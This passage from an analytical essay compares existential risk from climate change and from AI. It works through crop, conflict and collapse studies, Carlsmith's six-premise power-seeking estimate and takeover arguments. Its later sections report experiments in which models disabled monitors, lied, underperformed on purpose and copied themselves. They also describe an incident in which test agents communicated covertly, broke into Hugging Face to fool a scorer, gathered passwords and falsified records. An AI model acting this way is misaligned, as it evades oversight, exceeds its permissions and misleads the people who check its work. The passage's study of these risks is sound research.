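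Several studies from 2026 examine such years. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* compares climate models' projections of how much more often drought would dry out the soil across the breadbaskets in a world 2 degrees warmer. On average the models project more frequent droughts in most regions, but their projections differ, and the worst ones show what might happen at 2 degrees if the average is wrong. *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* examines years in which the area under drought exceeds the previous record by at least 5%. Moderately extreme droughts in several regions are enough to produce such a year, even if no single region has an unprecedented drought. The likelihood of the most extreme of these years remains poorly understood.

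*Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions* projects that by the end of the century, drought will affect 0.5 to 3 million square kilometres more cropland than in the past, and heatwaves 2 to 8 million more, in regions such as South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States. These figures measure exposure, and exposed land may still produce a harvest if farmers irrigate it or change crops.

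Trade can spread a shortage as well as relieve it. After heat and drought ruined much of its grain in 2010, Russia banned exports, and world wheat prices rose steeply. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a review of research, describes simulations in which warming drives marginal producers out of business and leaves a few very large exporters in more favorable climates. Each may grow more than before, but if the world relies on three breadbaskets instead of five, the failure of one does far more damage.

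The evidence for this first link is fairly good. Researchers have measured how heat and drought reduce yields, and seen export bans push up prices. The number of people who would die is much harder to estimate. Roughly a third of the world's cereals feed animals, so people could eat part of that grain in an emergency if they could afford it and governments let it cross borders.

### The projection of six billion deaths

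In *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality*, Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023) estimated how many people would starve under extreme warming. They used a scenario in which the planet warms by 8 to 12 degrees or more by 2100, taken from World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. They call this "runaway global warming", although it is not the runaway greenhouse that would boil the oceans. They took detailed projections of crop yields under a very high emissions scenario, sped them up to match the faster warming, and compared each country's food supply with its people's needs. The abstract gives about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100, while the results section gives about 5 billion, or 68% of the present population.

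Richards and colleagues accounted for the growth of cropland, although a common objection is that their model held it constant. They used a fixed map of land use from 2020 to prepare the yield data, but added cropland growth separately. The model's weakness is that this growth does not respond to falling yields. Farmers in the model do not clear extra land in Canada or Siberia when harvests fail in India, and nobody turns to unconventional foods that don't need cropland, though people would surely try both over nearly eighty years.

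Other simplifications make the estimated toll too low. The yield projections combined the harm from warming with the gains from better technology, so speeding them up also sped up the gains. The model includes calories but not vitamins or protein, and its economies keep growing even while billions starve.

How these errors balance is unclear, but a comparison with nuclear winter suggests that the toll is too high. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could leave about 5 billion people without food, because smoke would cool the world's cropland by about 16 degrees within a year or so. Warming of about 10 degrees, spread over most of a century, would probably leave people better able to feed themselves than such a war would. One critic guessed that the true toll would be less than a tenth of the published one. That guess is not based on a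 model, and even a tenth of the published 6 billion is 600 million people.

The scenario matters more for a comparison with AI. Richards and colleagues describe it as artificial and speculative. If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3 degrees of warming, the concentration would have to reach about 1,780 ppm to cause 8 degrees, whereas at today's rate of emissions it would be about 600 ppm in 2100. Their result is best read as an estimate of what might happen to the food supply if the planet became that hot within decades. Even then, billions of people would survive the century.

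### Displacement and war

Displacement would begin at much lower temperatures. Kemp and colleagues mapped the places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. These are now mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf coast, and about 30 million people live in them. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and fast population growth, 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070. Nobody knows how many of them would leave. *Groundswell* (2021), a World Bank study, projected that up to 216 million people in six regions could move within their own countries by 2050. Many of the poorest people would be unable to move, and migration would not necessarily lead to conflict.

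The best numbers on war come from *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019). Published studies had contradicted each other for years, so the team used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities where data are lacking. They chose 11 prominent researchers, including some who had reached opposite conclusions in print. Each was interviewed for six to eight hours, and then the whole group deliberated for two days.

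The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict over the past century. On average, they thought it had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts. They put the chance that climate change will substantially raise the risk at 13% with 2 degrees of warming and 26% with 4 degrees, assuming societies stay as rich or poor as they are now. Individual answers for 4 degrees ranged from 10% to 50%.

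The 26% figure is the probability that an existing risk will grow substantially, not the probability of a war. The experts ranked climate low among 16 causes of conflict, well below poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They also had low confidence in the mechanisms linking climate to conflict. A drought can make joining a rebel group more attractive to a farmer with nothing to harvest, but it can also lead neighbours to share water, or leave an armed band without food. The experts put the probability that investment in preventing conflict could reduce the danger at 67% for the conflicts so far and 57% in a world 4 degrees warmer.

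Mach and colleagues considered only organised conflict within countries, leaving out wars between states because the causes of different kinds of violence differ so much. Their percentages therefore do not apply to nuclear war, the kind of conflict that would matter most for human survival. *Climate Endgame* raises the possibility of "warm wars" between great powers over shrinking carbon budgets or attempts to cool the planet artificially, and its map marks the capitals of nuclear-armed states alongside areas of extreme heat and political instability. The map shows where these dangers might coincide, but not how often heat would lead to nuclear war, and there are no past cases from which to calculate this.

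### From failed states to global collapse

*Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) defines collapse as the loss of a society's ability to maintain security, the rule of law and the supply of necessities such as food and water. It describes three degrees of collapse. In a local collapse, vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world mostly adapts. In a "broken world", a term from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, cities and some national governments fail in many parts of the world, and those that remain suffer lasting shortages. In a global collapse, no functioning states remain, people have abandoned nearly all large cities, and the world's population has fallen considerably. Steel and colleagues imagine global collapse as the end of a process that could take a century or more.

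Steel and colleagues offer the Syrian civil war as an example of local collapse. Climate simulations suggest that human emissions made a drought like the one before the war more than twice as likely. Other researchers, including Jan Selby and colleagues in 2017, dispute that the drought caused much of the migration within Syria or that the migrants contributed much to the uprising. Steel and colleagues themselves say political conflict and incompetent government may have been crucial. Syria also shows some of the limits to how collapse spreads between countries. Turkey and Jordan took in millions of refugees, and the refugees' arrival in Europe contributed to the rise of right-wing populism there, but no European state collapsed.

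Steel and colleagues consider three ways that local collapse could lead to a broken world. Drought, heat and rising seas might directly destroy the basis of agriculture and water supply. Governments might respond to food shortages with export bans and wars, which would make adaptation harder and spread the harm. Climate change might also weaken societies so much that a pandemic or an unrelated war causes them to collapse.

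Archaeology supports the last two mechanisms better than the first. Past societies rarely collapsed because of a change in climate alone, and usually several stresses combined. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means people often coped with the weather when their institutions held. But it also means a society might collapse under a climate it could have adapted to. Steel and colleagues complain that writers on collapse seldom study successes, such as cities that built sea defences when the ground beneath them sank. Studying only collapses would make societies look more fragile than they are.

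All the historical cases were local, and most involved farming communities without global trade. Unlike a Maya city, a modern country can import grain after a failed harvest, but it also depends on distant ports, banks and power stations. Steel and colleagues accept that any account of how local collapses might grow into a global one is "somewhat speculative".

A societal collapse would become an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that does little harm in ordinary times but becomes serious after another disaster. For example, survivors of a nuclear war might find it harder to rebuild farming in a hot, unstable climate than in the mild one in which agriculture began. They might also lack the easily mined coal needed to industrialise again. Neither idea has been tested much. European civilisation survived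 the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people in the 1340s and 1350s, but the climate then was suitable for farming and much of the world was still intact.

### The dispute over *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues argue that these steps are uncertain partly because so few people have studied them. They cite counts showing that IPCC reports mention warming of 3 degrees or more too rarely given its probability. In another review, only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health (9%) contained a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the 14 special reports the IPCC had published was devoted to catastrophic climate change.

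Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such outcomes deserve study but thought that researchers already gave them too much prominence. By their count, the scenarios with the highest emissions make up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on the effects of climate change, though many experts now consider them implausible. They also rejected the scenario behind Kemp's map of extreme heat because it assumes that the world in 2100 still relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. On a high-emissions path they considered more plausible, warming would reach 2.1 to 3.5 degrees by 2100 and cost between 2% and 15% of world GDP. They added that income per person would more than double in most countries by then, even in a pessimistic economic future.

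The two counts measure different things, so both may be accurate. A paper on wheat yields in 2050 under the highest emissions counts toward Burgess's total even if it covers only 2 degrees of warming and never mentions famine. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues similarly argued that a high-warming scenario is not the same as a study of catastrophe. They also argued that modest warming could end in disaster if societies are fragile enough.

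They illustrated this with five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the effects on people, the fragility of societies and the human response. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers are independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the chain is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, or about 5%

The 99% is invented, and the calculation assumes that failure in any one layer is enough to kill a quarter of humanity. It may not be, because high emissions would do so only if the climate responded strongly and societies coped badly. If all five layers had to fail, and did so independently, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. But failure in one layer makes failure in others more likely, so the true chance is probably well above 1 in 10 billion. The example doesn't show how far above, and its 5% is not an estimate of the risk.

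Burgess's economic figures have their own gaps. What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), the long version of Halstead's argument, relies on similar figures, with damage equivalent to about 5% of world GDP at 4 degrees of warming. One model it cites adds up losses from flooding, poor harvests, undernourishment and heat deaths, among others, but omits war and state failure. GDP is also a poor measure of hunger. Agriculture makes up only about 4% of world output, so losing half of it, valued at present prices, would appear as a 2% loss. Because that share is so small, rich countries could afford to pay several times as much for food in an emergency, but many poor countries could not.

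Part of the disagreement is about the effects of discussing catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues note that mistaken forecasts of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worry that the agenda could make people feel hopeless and stop acting. Kemp and colleagues reply that research on nuclear winter helped the movement for disarmament. These are reasons for scientists to be careful about how they present their findings, but they are not evidence about how likely a collapse is.

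### What the lack of a demonstrated pathway means

History and models of food, trade and conflict show how harm could spread from one system to another. They do not give a probability of extinction, because no one has measured how often several of the steps leading to it occur, and the last steps have never happened. People draw opposite conclusions from these gaps.

Climate change is among the best-studied threats, as Beard and Kemp (2024) acknowledge in *Existential Change*, but decades of research have not found a convincing way for it to end humanity. This may be because the risk is low, given that societies have adapted to a great deal and most will be richer when the worst heat arrives. It may also be because researchers have hardly looked beyond crops and temperatures. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, takes a position closer to the middle, arguing that the IPCC's narrower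 range for climate sensitivity has made the worst scenarios less likely but that some extreme possibilities remain open.

An unsuccessful search for a plausible pathway to extinction should reassure us more if the search was likely to find one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that such a pathway exists. If researchers had an 80% chance of finding it if it existed, their failure to do so should lower that estimate to about 2%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. These numbers are made up, and they concern whether a pathway exists, not whether humanity would follow it.

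Researchers have studied lethal heat and falling average yields fairly thoroughly, and the first reading is better supported there. They have done much less work on how a food crisis could lead to a great-power war and then to a collapse without recovery. Even Mach's experts, who had a century of civil wars to draw on, were unsure how a drought leads to fighting.

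## Arguments that break AI risk into steps

Estimates of existential risk from AI rest mainly on arguments about how more capable systems would behave, because no society has ever lost control to its machines. Mach's experts, by contrast, could study a century of wars.

The central argument has four steps. First, people build AI systems more capable than themselves. Second, some of these systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Third, the misaligned systems gain power over people. Fourth, people are then unable to correct them.

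*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for expecting misalignment and a struggle for power. It is difficult to specify exactly what one wants, as King Midas found when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever aim an AI system has, it can usually achieve more with extra money and computing power, and it can achieve nothing once switched off. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it those goals and it has no hatred of humans. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

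### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

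| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
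| Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress. He did not defend that forecast in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He put the chance of strong incentives at 80% because planning and awareness should help with many tasks that people want done. The remaining 20% is for the possibility that collections of specialised tools do those tasks just as well.

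He found the premise about alignment harder to judge. It concerns whether a system would refrain from seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, not whether it would be safe in every conceivable one. This could be hard to achieve because developers select systems for measurable behaviour, and do not directly control or understand the aims that result. But developers can select strongly against visible attempts to gain power, test systems before release and limit their access. A misaligned system might pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if its aims extended beyond the test and nobody noticed the deception.

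Carlsmith thought that if tempting but unsafe AI systems existed, somebody would probably use them. The least cautious companies or governments would go first, and their rivals would feel pressure to follow. He was pessimistic about international cooperation to prevent this, and pointed to climate change as a precedent. However, $1 trillion in damage is a lot, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning first.

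Even a disaster on that scale would be far less severe than humans losing all control. Governments might ban some systems afterwards, and companies might recall others. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline of nuclear power in the United States, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans. Correction could still fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from the accidents, or if safer systems cost more and performed worse than risky ones. Misaligned systems might also behave well for years after release, until they had a good chance of taking control.

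Carlsmith counts a permanent and unintended loss of human control to AI systems as an existential catastrophe even if many people survive it. He leaves a 5% chance that a future run by such systems would turn out well. His total therefore includes outcomes other than extinction, unlike Halstead's figure for extinction from warming.

Of the 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe in the table, about 35 percentage points come from the possibility that people can't build the systems by 2070, and another 31 from the possibility that alignment proves manageable. Only 8 come from the possibility that people keep or regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster. Someone who is certain the systems will become feasible, and agrees with everything else, would put the chance of catastrophe at 7.9% instead of 5.1%.

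Changing two premises moves the result much further. The figures for alignment and for the final loss of control are both 40%, and Carlsmith had no measurements to fix either. Halving or doubling both gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.013, or 1.3%

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.206, or 21%

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his estimate of the overall risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

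### How far to trust the product

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a risk look too small. The arithmetic is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, but people find it hard to imagine that they have, and may not adjust their estimates for later steps enough.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with equal chances, and that disaster requires five steps. Each step has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Someone who looks at any one step alone will put it at 60%, and multiplying five of those gives 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The correct calculation is:

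(0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.3⁵) = 0.295 + 0.001 = 0.296, or about 30%

The 8% estimate is too low because each step that happens makes the others more likely. Once three steps have happened, the probability that alignment is hard has risen from 50% to 96%, which makes the other two steps likely.

The number of steps also affects the result. Many people hesitate to call anything in the future more than 90% likely. If they apply that limit to every step, the total probability can't exceed 35% for ten steps or 13% for twenty, however good the evidence is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this kind of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith tried to guard against it by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the two sets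 of numbers consistent. Merging steps can also hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

Carlsmith's premises don't cover every route to catastrophe. Scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems less capable than the ones he describes might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to harm or dominate others. Swoboda and colleagues treat these as a separate pathway to extinction, for example through engineered pathogens. An estimate of the total existential risk from AI would have to include them too.

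Some sceptics argue that an AI disaster depends on many conditions, and that the failure of any one would prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI already does harm, and that even a harmless system is dangerous in the wrong hands. They are right that one false premise would rule out Carlsmith's scenario without making AI safe. But their examples show only that AI can do harm, and any other route to an existential catastrophe needs its own argument and estimate.

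Omitting a route to catastrophe matters far less for Carlsmith's estimate than for Halstead's very small one, since an extra percentage point would only raise Carlsmith's total from 5% to 6%. But Halstead could rely on physics until he reached the effects on people, whereas nearly all of Carlsmith's numbers are personal judgements, and multiplying six judgements does not make the answer more precise. Carlsmith also warned that his story was very specific, that such stories usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

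### Objections to the premises

Many accounts of AI takeover assume that AI systems will improve their own design, and that each improved version will be better at making the next. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly and greatly surpass it.

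Thorstad objects that defenders of the singularity hypothesis often assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months, but a thousandfold increase is complete just before month 18, when the curve becomes infinite. Thorstad points out that a well-known model from 1960 extended the growth of world population in the same way and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

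He expects the growth of intelligence to slow as well, because good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip until at least 2014, but they did so by spending far more on research, which had become eighteen times less productive since 1971.

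Bottlenecks could slow self-improvement too. If developers can speed up 90% of a process by a factor of s but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes faster by:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

The gain is 5.3-fold when s is 10 and only 9.9-fold when s is 1,000. Mining materials and building chip factories are likely candidates for the slow part. Physics also sets limits, since the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide.

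Thorstad's evidence from performance is less convincing. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. On the rating scale for chess, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. There is no agreed scale of general intelligence that could settle the matter.

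These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion within months, but they only partly weaken Carlsmith's argument. It doesn't depend on an explosion, because the AI systems he describes only have to outperform the best humans at certain tasks that confer power. Slower progress would mainly give people more time to correct mistakes. If that halved the probability of a permanent loss of control, from 40% to 20%, his overall risk estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%.

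Swoboda and colleagues assessed three arguments that critics often make in the press. They found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One team member works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

A second argument holds that AI endangers humanity only through familiar human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice, so society should work on those instead of studying AI takeovers. This is partly right, since better regulation and more careful engineering would reduce many risks from AI. But if every failure to foresee a danger counts as a human failing, the claim is true of any technology and offers no guidance. People may also have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most.

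The remaining argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous system before it can cause a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Others point out that AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that someone could turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly everything, could copy itself to other computers, break into military networks or persuade people to help it. They are more hopeful about stopping such a system before anyone builds it. People would have to recognise the danger and agree to hold back, but no leading AI laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

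Their answer is strongest for the extreme case, in which the AI is by definition better than people at persuasion, planning and hacking. It is weaker for the less capable systems that would probably come first, because people might catch those and learn things that could help them control the next ones. Laboratories kept going after the 2023 letter, which shows that they will not stop for a hypothetical danger, but this is weaker evidence of what they and their governments would do after a trillion-dollar accident.

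### The case for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the view that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of steps, any of which could fail. They argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In their view, sufficiently capable systems would develop aims that conflicted with ours, and the contest that followed "wouldn't even be close".

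The near-certainty in the title depends on its first word. With Carlsmith's probabilities for feasibility and incentives left alone, and 95% for each of the other four premises, the total is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95⁴ = 0.42, or 42%

The total would rise to 81% if someone were certain to build the systems. A person could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what superhuman AI would do and still expect humanity to survive if governments prevented anyone from building it.

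Someone who expects disaster by default can instead multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. Suppose survival requires developers to give a system the right aims, notice any mistake in time and keep careless rivals from building a worse one. If each step has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance of survival is 12.5%. Pessimists can lower the estimated probability of survival by splitting it into more steps, and optimists can do the same for disaster, so the format of an argument can favour either side.

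Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between AI and humanity to a chess game between a modern program and a human champion, which shows how one can predict the winner without predicting the moves. But chess has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. A system trying to overpower humanity would have to act on incomplete information, and it would need factories, materials and slow experiments. The comparison also gives no reason to expect a conflict, because a chess program is an opponent from the start.

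Whether to expect an existential catastrophe from AI depends on how hard alignment is. Carlsmith put the chance that it will prove difficult at 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the aims of a sufficiently intelligent system would almost inevitably clash with ours, and if so there may be only one chance to get them right. Carlsmith gave more weight to what developers might learn from training and testing weaker systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, including some that researchers can test on real systems, such as the claim that some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. These tests don't show how a much more capable successor would behave.

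### Sudden takeover and gradual breakdown

Takeover by a superhuman system is only one way AI might cause an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classes takeover as a decisive risk, in which an abrupt event causes extinction or irreversible decline. It also describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

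Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices give criminals a way into larger networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single system in the story is superintelligent or tries to take over the world.

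One objection to accumulative risk is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains worldwide. Interconnection explains how a breakdown could spread, but not why the survivors would fail to rebuild, and societies recovered from the pandemic. She sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, but she gives no probability for either and acknowledges that interactions over many years are harder to model than a single event.

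Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. Her argument also resembles arguments that climate change could cause catastrophe indirectly. Steel and colleagues describe local failures that spread through export bans, shortages and war, and Kemp and colleagues look for feedbacks between damaged systems. In all three accounts, the outcome depends on how fragile institutions already are, and the step from a global breakdown to a permanent one is the least supported by evidence.

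A comparison must therefore use the same form for both risks.

| | Direct or decisive | Indirect or accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Lethal heat or runaway warming. Halstead struggled to get the chance of extinction above 1 in 100,000. | Failed harvests, displacement and war. The studies give no probability of an existential catastrophe. |
| AI | Takeover by misaligned systems. Carlsmith estimated 5% by 2070, later more than 10%. | Lost trust, unemployment, cyberattacks and war. Kasirzadeh gives no probability. |

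In the first column, AI is a much greater risk than climate change, even after allowing for Carlsmith's broader definition of catastrophe and the uncertainty in his estimates. Comparisons across the diagonal are unfair because they count indirect harm for one hazard but not the other.

The two columns differ more in the number and kind of causes than in speed. A takeover could also be gradual, with companies and governments handing one decision after another to misaligned systems. It would still belong in the first column, because the systems would end up in control.

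The second column has no numbers to compare, but both of its entries need an estimate of the chance that survivors never rebuild after a global collapse. If that chance were the same for both hazards, the greater risk would be the one more likely to cause a collapse. But the chance may differ, because a hotter climate would keep making farming difficult for centuries, whereas a long failure of the electricity supply would shut down most of the AI systems that had helped to cause it.

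## Experiments and incidents with AI systems

When Carlsmith set out his premises in 2021, researchers had little to observe because no AI system could work through a long task on its own. Researchers can now study parts of the first three steps of his argument: how capable AI systems are, whether they pursue aims their makers did not intend, and whether they acquire access that nobody gave them. The last step, in which people permanently lose the ability to correct these systems, has not happened, and researchers could not safely create it in an experiment.

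### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents, which can carry out many steps on a computer without waiting for a person, then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to find the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

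*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model can complete half the time. It put the horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, yet it failed every attempt at roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, since each is self-contained and a computer can score the result. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). The horizon also requires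 success only half the time, which is a low standard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour.

The strongest models are now too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test can still show that such a model handles long software tasks well, but not how well, or whether the trend has continued.

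Errors in timing the human professionals add to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible. If horizons double every seven months, a 30% correction delays the trend by less than four months, and a 60% correction by about nine months. The differences between kinds of work matter more. A hundredfold gap between two kinds of work equals almost four years of progress if both improve at the same pace.

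These results support Carlsmith's premise that people can build very capable planning systems. But METR's tasks do not cover military strategy or persuasion, two of the abilities he had in mind.

### Deception in the laboratory

Experiments on misalignment usually place a model in an invented situation and record what it does. Bengio and colleagues describe several such experiments. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on a test of dangerous abilities after researchers told them a high score would lead to limits on their use. In one study, a model copied to new servers what it had been told was its own code.

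A simpler experiment shows how an unintended aim can arise without deception. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training.

The researchers designed these situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results show that it can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary use. The models also typically failed in basic ways or got caught. However, leading models now regularly identify when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

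### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No person had directed them to do so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

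Records of the incident, including the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked, suggest that most of the agents joined the attack to learn more about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. They had found a way to cheat on their test within hours, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the effort did nothing for their scores, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents broke in to steal the test answers.

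OpenAI attributes the incident to four tendencies: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack probably went beyond what they had been asked to do, but went ahead anyway.

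This is the clearest case so far of AI agents seeking power that their makers did not intend them to have. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might help the group, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Several agents volunteered to end their own runs early to gather information for the rest, instead of resisting being switched off. The agents did all of this to get a passing score on a test, and the harm was far below Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion.

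The evidence of deception is mixed too. Agents falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, in small trials that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the scorer, although a person reading the same transcripts could have been misled.

People regained control, but slowly. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp their significance. The agents restored their means of communication on 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack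 as unsafe, but this is the company's own claim, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check it.

Their work was also limited because they spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July, and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour besides this breach, across all the major AI companies.

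### A biology trial with novices

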